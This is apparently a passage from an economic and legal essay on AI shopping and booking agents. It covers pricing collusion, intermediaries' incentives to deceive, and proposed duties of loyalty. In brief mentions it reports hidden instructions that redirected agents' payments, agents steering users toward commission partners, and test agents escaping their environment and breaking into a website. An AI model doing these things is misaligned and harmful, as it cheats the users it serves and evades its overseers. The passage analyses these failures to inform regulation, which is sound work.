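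Trading activity and the other usual explanations for wide spreads didn't account for NASDAQ dealers' avoidance of odd-eighth quotes, which raised the question of whether the dealers were tacitly colluding. Newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994. On 27 May, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft suddenly began to use odd eighths, and spreads in those shares fell by nearly half (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994, *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?*). Apple's dealers followed on the next trading day. Investors sued that summer, and the dealers' firms eventually agreed to pay about $1 billion in a settlement that left open whether the dealers had colluded.

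Other economists offered a more innocent explanation. Many brokers sent their orders to a preferred dealer even when another dealer had the best quote, as long as the preferred dealer matched that price. A dealer that narrowed its spread therefore won few extra orders and only forced all dealers, itself included, to trade at a worse price. *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* argues that this practice explains the missing eighths, and that shares' economic characteristics explain which shares lacked them. Kandel and Marx (1997), in *Nasdaq market structure and spread patterns*, show in a model that when prices move in fixed steps, competition among dealers need not push spreads down to the dealers' costs.

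These arguments explain why spreads could stay wide without a conspiracy. They have more trouble with the speed of the change, since dealers' costs and routing arrangements can hardly have been transformed on the day the story appeared. Christie and Schultz (1999), in *The initiation and withdrawal of odd-eighth quotes among Nasdaq stocks*, later studied 67 shares whose dealers took up odd eighths and 58 whose dealers dropped them. The switch often took no more than a day. Barclay (1997), in *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq*, looked at shares that moved from Nasdaq to an exchange. Spreads fell at once in those that had lacked odd eighths but not in the others. (Barclay was a consultant to the investors who were suing.)

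Tacit collusion is hard to keep up if any member can quietly undercut the rest. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) suggest that Nasdaq made collusion easier by displaying the name of the dealer behind each quote, which let other dealers harass a price-cutter or refuse to trade with it. Dealers could also post quotes anonymously on newer electronic networks, and there they more often used the prices they avoided on Nasdaq.

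A client pays the wider spread whichever explanation is right. An AI assistant that sends purchases to partner shops in return for a promise to match the lowest price would recreate the preferred-dealer arrangement. That promise leaves other shops with little reason to cut their prices. A marketplace could hide sellers' names from one another until a deal closes, but a seller could get around this by posing as a buyer.

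### Algorithms that stop undercutting

Prices can stay high even when the sellers are programs that have no way to cooperate. *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets* (Colliard, Foucault and Lovo, 2025) describes an experiment in which two pricing algorithms compete for a million clients, one at a time. In dollar terms, each client is offered a share that is equally likely to be worth $4 or nothing. Each client values the share at its true worth plus or minus a personal amount, so clients buy more often when it is worth $4, and the algorithms face adverse selection. Each algorithm sets a price, and the client buys at the lower one if it is below her valuation.

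A seller would break even at $2.68. The algorithms ended up charging $4.97 on average, and they finished above the break-even price in all 1,000 repetitions. They learned to protect themselves by charging more when clients were better informed, but they failed to learn to undercut each other.

The algorithms use a simple method called Q-learning. Each one keeps an estimate of the profit from each of 139 possible prices. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes it picks one at random. After every client, it moves its estimate for that price 1% of the way towards the profit it made. The random picks become rarer over time.

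Suppose both algorithms charge $5.00. Each can expect to make 30 cents per client. If one of them dropped to $4.90 it could expect 59 cents, because it would no longer have to share the clients. But it never observes an expected profit. On any one client it makes $4.90 if the share turns out to be worthless, 90 cents if it is worth $4, and nothing if the client walks away. These results have a standard deviation of about $1.35, more than four times the 29 cents it stands to gain. (The paper also gives $1.71, but that figure matches its version without adverse selection.)

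Each algorithm randomly tries each price only about 90 times. An average of 90 results is typically off by 14 cents, and the rival keeps changing its own price, so older results become misleading. After some unlucky results at $4.90, the algorithm goes back to $5.00 and may not try $4.90 again before its random trials run out. When Colliard and colleagues held the rival's price at $5.00, the other algorithm most often learned to charge $4.90.

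The algorithms can't observe earlier prices, so neither can punish the other for cutting its price. Their pricing is therefore not collusion in the usual sense, and an investigator would find no agreement to prosecute. Increasing the number of algorithms to ten helped, but only gradually. Smaller price steps sometimes made things worse because they spread the same number of trials over more prices. The algorithms raised their prices within a few hundred clients when the cost of adverse selection rose, but left them unchanged when it fell.

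The algorithms would set more competitive prices if they experimented more, but the companies that own them have little reason to pay for the experiments. Experimenting means trying random prices, which loses money in the short run. If one company's algorithm learned to undercut the other's, the other would eventually respond, and both companies would earn less.

Q-learning starts with no prior knowledge, whereas a language model has already learned that lower prices attract customers. The learning method also affects whether dealers reach competitive prices. In *Equilibria and Learning in Competitive Market Making*, Onger and Foscari (2026) study dealers that quote both a bid and an ask to a trader who knows the share's value and always trades. If that value is equally likely to be anything from $90 to $110, competing dealers should bid $95 and ask $105. Onger and Foscari prove that, under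 certain conditions, dealers approach such prices over time if their learning method leaves no "internal regret" and the price steps are small enough. A dealer has no internal regret if, for each price it charged, it could not have earned more by replacing that price with another one every time it was used. The algorithm stuck at $5.00 has internal regret, since charging $4.90 would have earned it almost twice as much.

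An auditor with a company's pricing logs could run the same check. Checking only whether dealers widen their spreads together would be less reliable. In Onger and Foscari's model, the spread grows in proportion to the uncertainty about the share's value, so if the range became $80 to $120, every dealer's spread would double to $20 without coordination.

### Buyers who take the first offer

A seller gains from cutting its price only if buyers compare offers. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market in which AI assistants shopped for 100 invented customers among 300 businesses, each with its own agent. A customer might want the cheapest crispy flautas from a restaurant with live music and outdoor seating. The assistant could search, ask the businesses questions, receive offers and pay.

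When the search tool supplied the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for their customers. They did worse with ordinary search, and a longer list of results didn't help. In the restaurant market, showing the models 100 results instead of 3 cut customers' total gains by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they were shown.

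Every model also favoured whichever business replied first. Assistants accepted the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time and almost never accepted the third. This doesn't hurt the client when the offers are equally good, but an assistant that pays as soon as it has an acceptable offer will miss a better one that arrives later. Bansal and colleagues suspect that this is partly why longer lists led to worse purchases.

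If real assistants behave this way, a shop that charges $20 and answers in one second will usually beat a shop that charges $15 and answers in three. Shops would then spend money on faster replies rather than lower prices. Newer models may be slower to accept an offer than these 2025 models, but a marketplace can avoid relying on that by collecting offers until a deadline and passing them all to the assistant at once, in random order.

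### When rivals' biases cancel out

Clients of an AI assistant also have to worry about biased advice, and here competition may do more for them than it does on price. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, show that a client can sometimes get advice as good as an honest adviser's from a set of advisers who are all biased. One of their examples is a doctor who consults AI models sponsored by drug companies. The numbers here are invented. Each model cares about the patient, but it adds 4 points if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug and subtracts 4 if the doctor prescribes the rival's:

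| Doctor prescribes | Benefit to the patient | Model A's score | Model B's score | Average of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 6 | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Drug B | 9 | 5 | 13 | 9 |

The average score equals the patient's benefit, because one sponsor's gain is the other's loss. Suppose the doctor relies on model A and prescribes drug A, and model B scores only 2. This arrangement can't last, because if model B's owner made it an honest adviser, the doctor would switch to it and prescribe drug B, and model B would score 13.

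The general result needs a weighted average of the models' scores that comes close to the client's own interests. Write *u* for the client's benefit, *U*ᵢ for the score of model *i* and *w*ᵢ for its weight, where the weights are not negative and add up to one. For some constant *c*, every possible action and every state of the world must satisfy

|Σ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ + *c* − *u*| ≤ ε.

If the client picks the model that serves her best, then in any stable outcome she does at most 2ε worse than she would with a perfectly aligned model. The proof generalises the doctor's case. If she did worse than that, the models would on average gain by becoming the honest adviser, so at least one of them would do it. The result holds even if nobody knows the weights, as long as they exist.

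No suitable weighting of the advisers' preferences exists when all the advisers lean the same way. Suppose both companies also gain 4 points whenever the doctor prescribes any drug instead of rest. No weighting removes that shared preference, so the smallest possible ε is now 2, and the patient can lose up to 4 points. AI assistants paid by commission have a shared preference of this kind, since none of them earns anything when a client who is short of rent asks the landlord for another week. A single assistant paid only by its clients would restore the condition, if clients could recognise that assistant.

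The theorem assumes that the client knows how each model will behave before she chooses one, and that companies can't change their models afterwards. It also assumes that companies care about what the client does even when she uses somebody else's model. A drug company does care about this, but a company that earns a commission only when people use its assistant also has a motive to attract users, which the theorem leaves out.

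Collina and colleagues tested the averaging idea with 100 versions of a model, each given differently worded instructions. The versions rated 1,000 ethical scenarios and a set of films. The best weighted combination had about half the error of the best single version on ethics and a quarter on films. A plain average did worse than the best single version on films, so the weights matter. But the versions differed in the wording of their instructions rather than in who paid them, so the test provides little evidence about commercial bias.

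### What it costs to lose a client

Suppose an intermediary makes an honest profit of *m* from a client in every period. It values a dollar next period at δ dollars today, where δ also allows for the chance that the client would have left anyway. It now has a chance to deceive her for an extra gain of *g*. With probability *p* she finds out and never comes back. Her future business is worth

δ*m* + δ²*m* + δ³*m* + … = δ*m* / (1 − δ),

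so honesty pays if

*g* ≤ *p*δ*m* / (1 − δ).

If *m* is $1 and δ is 0.9, the customer's future business is worth $9. An intermediary that is certain to be found out will stay honest unless deceit brings in more than $9. If the chance of being found out is only 10%, the limit falls to 90 cents, less than the $1 it would earn from one more honest transaction.

| Chance that the client finds out and leaves | Limit when δ = 0.5 | Limit when δ = 0.9 | Limit when δ = 0.99 |
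|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1.00 | $9.00 | $99.00 |
| 10% | $0.10 | $0.90 | $9.90 |
| 1% | $0.01 | $0.09 | $0.99 |

The same limit applies to an intermediary that plans to deceive its client at every opportunity, because the shorter relationship offsets the extra income.

Reputation works best for frequent purchases. An agent that orders groceries every week risks losing years of business if it inflates one bill. But someone who hires an agent to help buy a house may not return for a decade, and the agent would gain far more from deceiving them once.

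The chance of detection is the weakest part of the formula. When a chatbot in the e-book experiment hid its aim, only 15% of people noticed any bias. A real client who noticed would also have to care enough to leave. In the markets run on GPT-5.1, letting clients recognise experts from earlier rounds did little to stop cheating.

Clients can raise the odds by sharing what they find. If each deceived client has a 1% chance of noticing, a company that deceives 500 of them has less than a 1% chance of going unnoticed. If one convincing complaint could drive away all the other clients, *p* would be close to one. An AI company that runs the same agent for everyone is more exposed to this than a lone estate agent. But it may be able to tell which clients are least likely to notice, and deceive only them.

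### Competition shrinks the penalty

The limit on deceit is proportional to the honest profit *m*, which competition reduces. If rivals force that profit down from $1 to 10 cents, the limit falls from $9 to 90 cents, even when detection is certain. A market maker that only breaks even would lose nothing if a client left.

Turned around, the condition gives the smallest profit that keeps an intermediary honest:

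*m* ≥ *g*(1 − δ) / (*p*δ).

If deceit brings in $2, the chance of detection is 10% and δ is 0.9, the intermediary has to make at least $2.22 on every honest transaction for honesty to be worthwhile. Clients would have to pay that much above cost. A rival could charge $1 above cost, and clients who can't tell the difference would choose it and be cheated. Clients who understood the problem would be suspicious of an unusually cheap intermediary.

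Protecting the intermediary from rivals doesn't solve this. The camera broker makes a large profit, but its clients have nowhere else to go, so they may come back even after they find out it cheated them. In the formula, *m* is high and *p* is close to zero.

Raising *p* is usually better. Doubling the chance of detection to 20% halves the necessary profit to $1.11. If the checks cost less than the $1.11 saved on each transaction, clients can get honest service at lower prices.

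### Putting money at stake

An intermediary can also put up a deposit, *D*, that it forfeits if someone proves it cheated. If *q* is the chance of proof, honesty pays when

*g* ≤ *p*δ*m* / (1 − δ) + *qD*.

Suppose competition has eliminated profits, deceit brings in $2, and clients can prove one case in ten. A deposit of $20 per transaction is then enough to make deceit unprofitable. It costs much less than the $2.22 profit that reputation would need, because an honest intermediary gets the deposit back. At 5% interest, tying up $20 for a week costs about two cents. Deposits therefore suit a competitive market better than reputation does, as long as clients can quickly tell whether they were deceived. If a bad roof repair takes two years to leak, the deposit has to be held for two years, which costs $2.

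A company that backs a million open transactions with one $1 million deposit has only $1 at stake on each if its agent cheats everybody at once. If the client receives the forfeited money, she has a reason to invent complaints, so somebody independent has to judge them.

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) considers such stakes for AI agents that hire other agents. An agent that needs a contract summarised can search a public registry for one that advertises the skill. The listing includes instructions for sending a request, but not how often the answers are right. Poor agents can make the same claims as good ones at no cost, so good agents earn nothing extra for being reliable, as in Akerlof's market for used cars. Errors also compound when agents work in a chain. If three agents are each right 85% of the time, the final answer is right only about 61% of the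 time.

Mittal's condition for honest advertising is that a false claim must cost more to keep up than it brings in. The cost can come from tests, lost future business or a forfeited stake. Many agents that make false claims aren't lying, since a language model can be wrong about its own ability. A stake still gives the agent's owner a reason to test the agent before advertising it.

Making agents forfeit their stake after any wrong answer would punish honest agents too, because one that truthfully claims to be right 91% of the time is still wrong 9% of the time. Judging agents on a batch of tasks would be fairer. An agent that is right 91% of the time would almost never get fewer than 80 out of 100 correct, so a score of 70 would be good evidence that the claim was false.

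### Records that others can check

A client who has never used an intermediary has to rely on other people's experience, which sellers can fake. Bansal and colleagues let some businesses in their simulated market add false awards, invented reviews, scare stories about rivals or hidden instructions to their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but GPT-4o and two smaller open models were easy to fool, and the hidden instructions often redirected all their payments to the dishonest businesses.

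Mittal proposes records that a stranger can verify. An independent tester runs a public set of tasks on an agent and publishes a signed transcript, with enough detail for anyone to repeat the test. These transcripts go into a public log that nobody can edit. The tester then mainly certifies what happened rather than judging the agent, and it can put up a deposit of its own, which it loses if a repeat test shows that it inflated the result. Each record names the version of the agent and expires after a set period, or as soon as the company changes the underlying model. Otherwise a company could earn a good record with an expensive model and then quietly switch to a cheap one.

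Clients can also check for themselves by slipping in a task whose answer they already know. This works for a summary or a price search, but less well for advice about which house to buy, where nobody knows the right answer. Mittal acknowledges that a tester can still mislead people through its choice of tasks, and that when abilities are expensive to retest, clients must again trust the tester's word. The proposal is theoretical, and Mittal has not tested it on real agents.

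Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, compared several remedies in a simulation. Eighteen copies of the model DeepSeek-V3, told to care only about their own gains, each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. An agent lost 1 point for each unit it made and gained 3 for each needed unit it consumed. In any trade, it could take its partner's goods and deliver nothing. Over 200 rounds, the researchers introduced as many as 16 agents programmed to cheat.

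One remedy was a public reputation score, which started at 1. After each trade, the new score was 90% of the old one, plus 0.1 if the agent had delivered. An agent that cheated in every tenth trade would keep a score between about 0.85 and 0.94, which a partner might easily put down to a few honest mistakes. Another was a binding contract with a penalty of 6 points for failing to deliver, twice the value of a stolen unit. The simulation enforced the contract every time, so victims never had to prove anything.

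The most resilient remedy was a mediator that either carried out both sides of a trade or cancelled it. Ng and Shen then replaced the programmed cheats with AI agents and rewrote the agents' instructions six times to find the most damaging attack. The worst attack reduced the honest agents' gains by 13.3%, but trade continued.

Unlike a real mediator, the simulated one could see everything that mattered, because a delivery either happened or didn't. A real mediator can confirm that a hotel booking exists without knowing whether the hotel suited the client. The simulated mediator also had nothing to gain, whereas a company offering the same service would want to be paid, and its clients would have to ask whether anyone else was paying it too.

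## Whom an AI intermediary must serve

Reputation and deposits discourage dishonesty because a dishonest intermediary can lose both. The law can also specify directly whose interests an intermediary must put first, and the rule differs for dealers and brokers.

Suppose a shop bought a laptop for $700 and offers it for $900. As a dealer, it has to deal fairly, so it may not lie about the laptop's age or condition. But it doesn't have to mention that it paid $700 or that the shop next door charges $850, because buyers know that a shop wants a good price for its own goods.

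Now suppose a woman pays a broker $20 to find her the same laptop. If the broker knows about the shop next door, it has to tell her. If the first shop offers the broker $50 for the sale, the broker may keep the money only if she knows about it and agrees. The broker owes her a duty of loyalty, which means it must act in her interest and may not profit from a conflict of interest it has hidden. Lawyers call anyone with such a duty a fiduciary. Doctors, lawyers and many financial advisers have similar duties.

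Loyalty requires more than getting the client a good price. A stockbroker can satisfy the duty of best execution by getting the best available price for a share the client should never have bought. An adviser who recommended that share for a secret commission would be disloyal even if the client got the best price.

### Shop assistant or buyer's agent

An AI agent may recommend a product, negotiate the price and pay for it. When one of OpenAI's dots buys from an outside shop, it does a broker's job. Walmart's Sparky is closer to a shop assistant, and few people would expect it to send them to a rival. Sparky may need only a dealer's duties, as long as shoppers know it works for Walmart.

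Other products mix the roles of dealer and broker. Amazon's "Buy for Me" feature buys from other companies' websites while the shopper stays in Amazon's app. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) reports that Amazon's programme for outside merchants now lists more than 100 million products from over 400,000 sellers. Amazon is a dealer when it sells its own laptop and more like a broker when it orders one from another company. A shopper who asks Amazon's assistant for a good laptop could end up with either one.

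A company that could choose its own label would use the small print to call itself a dealer. In *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) propose a test based on what the user has delegated instead. A company would owe loyalty when its agent acts on a user's behalf with delegated authority, and only within the delegated task. The idea comes from an American pension law of 1974, which makes a firm a fiduciary only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions. Amazon could still sell its own laptops at a profit, but it would owe loyalty to a user who told its agent to find a good one and buy it.

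This test could miss much of today's steering. In the e-book experiment, for example, the chatbot only gave advice, and people made the choice. Because most AI assistants still only advise shoppers, a duty of loyalty should cover recommendations too, as it does for human advisers.

### The Stanford proposal

Genasci Smith and colleagues would place the duty on developers, which train the models, and on deployers, which offer agents to the public. The software can't bear the duty because the law doesn't recognise it as a person. Courts are unlikely to impose the duty on companies under existing law, so Congress would have to create it. A company becomes someone's legal agent only if that person directly controls what it does, and no user controls OpenAI in this way.

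The companies would have four obligations:

1. They must disclose any business relationship that could influence the agent, such as a referral fee or a share of revenue.
2. They must not let the agent steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially harm the users' interests.
3. They may use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else.
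4. They must get the user's consent before the agent takes certain high-stakes actions, such as some financial transactions.

The third obligation would stop a company from passing a client's reservation price to the agents that sell to her. A lawyer who trades shares on a client's secrets breaches the duty of loyalty even if the client loses nothing, and Genasci Smith and colleagues want the same principle to apply to shopping agents. The obligation would also be easier to enforce than a rule against overcharging, because the client would only need a log showing that the seller's agent had read her reservation price. She wouldn't have to prove what a second-hand lamp should have cost.

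The other obligations have gaps. An extra $5 on one purchase may not count as material harm, but it adds up to $50 million if 10 million users each pay it once. The third obligation also lets companies use the data for advertising or training once users consent, and many people consent without reading the terms. The proposal would begin with sectors that already have fiduciary duties, such as healthcare and finance, so it would not at first cover one of the brief's examples, a travel agent that books an expensive partner hotel without mentioning cheaper and better-reviewed ones.

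### Why disclosure and lawsuits fall short

A disclosure helps only people who have the time and skill to judge it and another service they can switch to. Genasci Smith and colleagues add that users may never see the options their agent rejected. Someone who reads "we may earn a commission" doesn't know that the agent rejected a hotel that was $40 cheaper. The e-book experiment supports their argument, because its "Sponsored" labels failed even though they were much more prominent than a line in the terms of service.

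Private lawsuits have a different weakness. Victims don't notice successful steering, and each usually loses too little to justify hiring a lawyer. A class action could combine 10 million claims of $5, but somebody would first have to discover the steering.

Regulators can investigate without waiting for a victim to complain. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and its guidelines on endorsements require companies to disclose connections that might affect a recommendation's credibility. Its AI cases so far have mainly been against companies that exaggerated what their AI could do, such as DoNotPay, which advertised an "AI lawyer". Genasci Smith and colleagues think the FTC could also treat harmful steering as an unfair practice, but it is unclear whether the agency will. They also want companies to report to the FTC when an agent causes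 financial damage or seriously departs from a user's instructions.

### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed a federal duty of this kind. He published a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act in June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051. It is pending before the Senate Commerce Committee, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

The bill would let people send an agent of their choice to any large online platform. The discussion draft, the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), defines a large platform as one with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in a month. The agent's provider would first have to register with the FTC. In return for access, the agent would have to:

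- protect the user's data, and never use it for advertising or profiling;
- avoid benefiting itself at the user's expense or causing foreseeable harm;
- follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations;
- act with the care and skill of an ordinarily prudent person;
- keep real-time records and show them to the user on request.

Users couldn't waive these duties by contract or by clicking "I agree". That makes the draft stricter than the Stanford proposal, which allows other uses of data with consent. The FTC would also count each affected user as a separate violation when it set a fine. A company that steered 10 million people by $5 each could then be fined far more than it earned from doing so, even if no client sued.

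Warner's draft is less precise than the Stanford proposal about who owes the duties. It imposes them on the agent and requires the agent's provider to take reasonable measures to ensure that the agent complies. It prohibits conduct that benefits "the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user", but a provider's lawyer might argue that this doesn't cover commissions, because they benefit the provider rather than the agent. The draft also leaves the FTC to decide whether a platform's own assistant should have special terms, so it is unclear how much loyalty Walmart's assistant, Sparky, would owe a shopper.

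The bill doesn't settle who bears the loss if an agent makes an honest mistake. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected. The loss could fall on the user, the hotel, the booking site or the agent's provider.

Other proposals in Congress deal with different harms. In late September Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, called for a law to make technology companies liable for attacks by their AI agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). That would cover an agent that hacks a hospital but probably not one that books the wrong hotel. A House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. There is little state law to rely on instead.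 Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in 2024, but replaced it with a narrower one in May 2026, before it took effect.

### Several companies behind one agent

Suppose an agent on a travel website books a client into a hotel that costs $80 more than a similar one nearby. The website had told the agent to favour partner hotels. The AI company that trained the model could have taught it to refuse such instructions. A hotel-search tool returned a list with commission links, and the client had told the agent to book without asking her again. The website, the AI company, the tool's provider and the client all contributed to the result and can blame one another.

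Blame should start with the website, which wrote the instruction, took the commission, dealt with the client and can check its own prompt more easily than anyone else can. The company that trained the model may serve thousands of websites and can't read every instruction in advance. But it can test whether its model deceives users when asked to, as the flight-booking researchers did, and it should share the blame if it sells a model that fails that test. If the law lets the client recover her whole $80 from either company, the two can divide the cost by contract, and she doesn't have to work out how much of the loss each one caused.

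Loyalty is harder to ensure when agents hire other agents. Warner's draft lets an agent delegate its authority only with the user's specific permission, and the second agent owes the user the same duties as the first. Without this rule, a loyal agent could hand a hotel search to a disloyal one.

The draft also treats people who run an agent for themselves as providers. A hobbyist with an open-source agent on a home computer would have to register with the FTC before the agent could use a platform's official interface. This seems excessive, since the provider and the user are the same person and can hardly have conflicting interests.

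### Agents that clients bring themselves

A client who controls her own agent may not need much law to keep it loyal. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, distinguish a representative, who acts for one side, from a go-between, who moves between the two. They describe today's platforms as go-betweens that serve themselves and set the rules for everyone else. A platform agent, meaning one that belongs to such a platform, would also serve the platform's interests, but it would have far more information about its user than platforms have now.

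A platform agent would also be harder to leave than a search engine, because an assistant that has learned a person's habits for years gives better service than a new one can. Kapoor and colleagues also worry that people who rely on an agent will stop doing their own research and so be less likely to notice when it favours the platform's partners. They expect platform agents to dominate by default, because the platforms already have the users, the data and billions of dollars of investment to recoup.

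Kapoor and colleagues propose an alternative, the "agent advocate", which the user controls and acts only for her. It could run on her own computer or in an encrypted private cloud. If every buyer and seller had an advocate, they would still need a service to match them, but the advocates could monitor that service and move elsewhere if it cheated. The researchers also call for public access to computing and to capable models that no platform owns, open technical standards, and regulation to stop platforms from shutting rivals out.

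A user who runs her own agent avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, since nobody pays the agent a commission unless she arranges it. But she still depends on whoever trained the model, and she can't easily check whether it favours certain brands. If a free model she runs at home gets a booking wrong, she bears the loss and may have nobody to sue, whereas a large company can refund a booking that its agent got wrong. An independent provider that charges a subscription and accepts a duty of loyalty might suit most people better than running their own agent.

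### Retailers that keep agents out

An outside agent is useful only if retailers will deal with it. Retailers differ in how much they allow, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). The shopping channel QVC lets agents complete purchases. The fashion company Tapestry sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents off its own checkout. When a shopper picks a Walmart product in Google's Gemini, Walmart's own assistant, Sparky, takes over the basket and handles the last step. Amazon blocks outside agents while it builds its own.

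Amazon's choice about whether to let AI agents buy on its website matters most, because shoppers still made 59.7% of their most recent AI-assisted purchases there. An agent that can't buy there may miss the best offer, even if it is loyal to the shopper.

Amazon also sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser has an assistant that shops in users' Amazon accounts at their request. Amazon alleged that the assistant hid that it was an AI agent and broke the site's terms, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop, reasoning that users' permission wasn't enough without Amazon's. An appeals court lifted the order on 4 August. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), it held that on these facts the user, not the AI tool, "accesses" the site under the federal anti-hacking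 law.

The ruling makes it harder to treat a shopper's agent as an intruder, but it doesn't require Amazon to let the agent in. Warner's bill would require that, though a platform could still set security standards and charge heavy users a fee in proportion to its costs. It would have to report each refusal to the FTC. Platforms have reasons for caution. In July, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

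### What a loyal assistant is worth once sellers respond

Even a perfectly loyal agent may save its client less than it first appears to, because sellers can change their prices. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants*, simulated a car-rental market in which AI models played the renters, their assistants and six rental companies. The companies charged about $70 a day for a car that cost them $80, and made up the loss with two fees. Renters paid up to $15 if they returned the car without refuelling it, a task no software could do for them. They also paid up to $12 for extras that the company had preselected on the form, which an assistant could cancel online before a deadline.

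Half the renters received an assistant. Theory predicted that the rest would pay for it. If a fee brings in $10 per customer and half the customers stop paying it, the company has to raise its daily rate by $5 to earn the same. Renters without an assistant would then pay the higher rate and the fee. Huang and Xiao first forecast the outcome with simple programs that followed fixed rules, then ran 30 markets with AI models:

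| Renters | Change in spending per day |
|---|---|
| With an assistant, if companies change nothing | −$13.70 |
| With an assistant, after companies respond | −$8.70 |
| Without an assistant, forecast | +$3.60 |
| Without an assistant, result | +$0.38, give or take $0.94 |

The renters with assistants kept nearly two thirds of the saving. The companies raised their daily rate by $4.40 but also cut the fees, which helped everyone, so renters without assistants paid about the same as before.

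This result may depend on unusually careful customers. The simulated renters read the terms on 82.5% of days, whereas at most 1% of real online shoppers open a software licence. In another version, AI-run companies faced simple simulated renters who didn't read the terms, and unassisted renters paid $5.60 more, though that estimate is too uncertain to rule out zero. Still, companies have less reason to give up hidden fees when few customers look for them.

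Huang and Xiao's assistants belonged to the renters and took no commission, so the simulation doesn't compare them with a platform's agents, but it does suggest where the two would differ. Getting a car at all accounted for $3.70 of the $8.70. Without help, about 15% of renters never finished booking and had to take taxis for $120. A platform would also want its agent to complete those bookings. The other $5.00 came from lower bills, and a platform that takes a share of the companies' fees has little reason to cancel them.

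The companies' best defence was to require cancellation by phone, which cut the share of assisted renters who cancelled in time from 97% to at most 13%. Warner's bill would do little about this requirement, because few rental companies have 50 million American customers, and a large platform that makes everyone phone is treating agents and people alike. An agent that can make phone calls would help renters more than the bill would.

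### When an honest shortlist does harm

An assistant can also leave a client worse off without favouring anyone. Guo and colleagues study a market with a high-quality, a medium and a cheap product. Shoppers give too much weight to price or quality, whichever stands out more in a comparison. A platform sells two of the products, and its AI assistant can find all three. The assistant knows each shopper's tastes and honestly shows her the two products that are best for her.

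Suppose a shopper compares two blenders at a time and gives a difference in quality only half the weight it deserves.

| Blender | Worth to her | Price without the assistant | Price with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | $200 | $100 | $90 |
| Medium | $150 | Not on the platform | $60 |
| Cheap | $40 | $30 | $25 |

Without the assistant, she compares the best blender with the cheap one. The best is worth $160 more to her but feels worth only $80 more. It costs $70 more, so she buys it and gains $100. With the assistant, competition has lowered the prices, and she compares the best blender with the medium one. The best is worth $50 more to her but feels worth only $25 more. It costs $30 more, so she buys the medium one and gains $90. She ends up $10 worse off, even though the best blender got cheaper and the assistant showed it to her.

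In the model, shoppers as a group still gain here, so a few people's losses aren't a reason to ban such assistants. But those losses are hard to address through a duty of loyalty, because the assistant took no commission and ranked the products correctly, and so would meet all four of the Stanford obligations. A user's own agent would have done the same harm by showing her the same pair. A duty of care might cover such harm if courts expected a prudent adviser to know how people compare things.

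An agent that picked one blender and asked her to approve it would have chosen the best one, and she would have gained $110. So an agent can be required to get a client's consent to a purchase without making her choose from a list. However, sellers set different prices when they expect agents to choose. Guo and colleagues find that the platform's preferred design, in which an agent chooses and the platform sells the high- and medium-quality products, sometimes leaves both the platform and its shoppers worse off than without AI.

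### What loyalty would cost

A strict duty of loyalty could eliminate some free AI agents. Davis Wright Tremaine expects Warner's bill to strain businesses that depend on advertising and profiling, and to push providers towards subscriptions and flat fees. Most people who use ChatGPT don't pay for it. If free agents disappeared, many of these people might have no agent and lose the kind of help that got the simulated renters their cars.

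An agent that is free but disloyal can even be the better deal. Suppose a loyal agent costs $240 a year, while a free one takes commissions that add $5 to each purchase. Anyone who makes fewer than 48 purchases a year saves money with the free one. But users can't make that choice sensibly unless they know about the added $5.

An agent can be loyal to its user and still take some payments from sellers. The Stanford proposal would let an agent take a disclosed commission as long as it didn't steer users in harmful ways. If every seller paid the same, the company running the agent would have little reason to favour any of them. Warner's ban on using data for advertising is harder to reconcile with Meta's main business.

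Compliance also costs small companies more per user. If registration, record-keeping and audits cost $1 million a year, a provider with 10 million users pays ten cents per user, while one with 10,000 users pays $100. A law meant to free people from the large platforms could therefore leave them with few alternatives. Lighter rules for small providers would help, but small providers are also the least able to compensate clients.

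AI companies may argue that nobody can specify what loyalty requires of a system they don't fully understand. Owens and Law (2026), in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, reply that this would be a reason not to release the agent rather than a reason not to regulate it. Their answer works for booking a flight, where the client has given her criteria and the agent can find the cheapest ticket that meets them. It works less well for choosing a quiet hotel near the station, where two loyal agents could disagree. In such cases, the law requires human advisers to take reasonable care and have no hidden conflicts of interest, but not to give the best possible answer.

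### Where a dealer is enough

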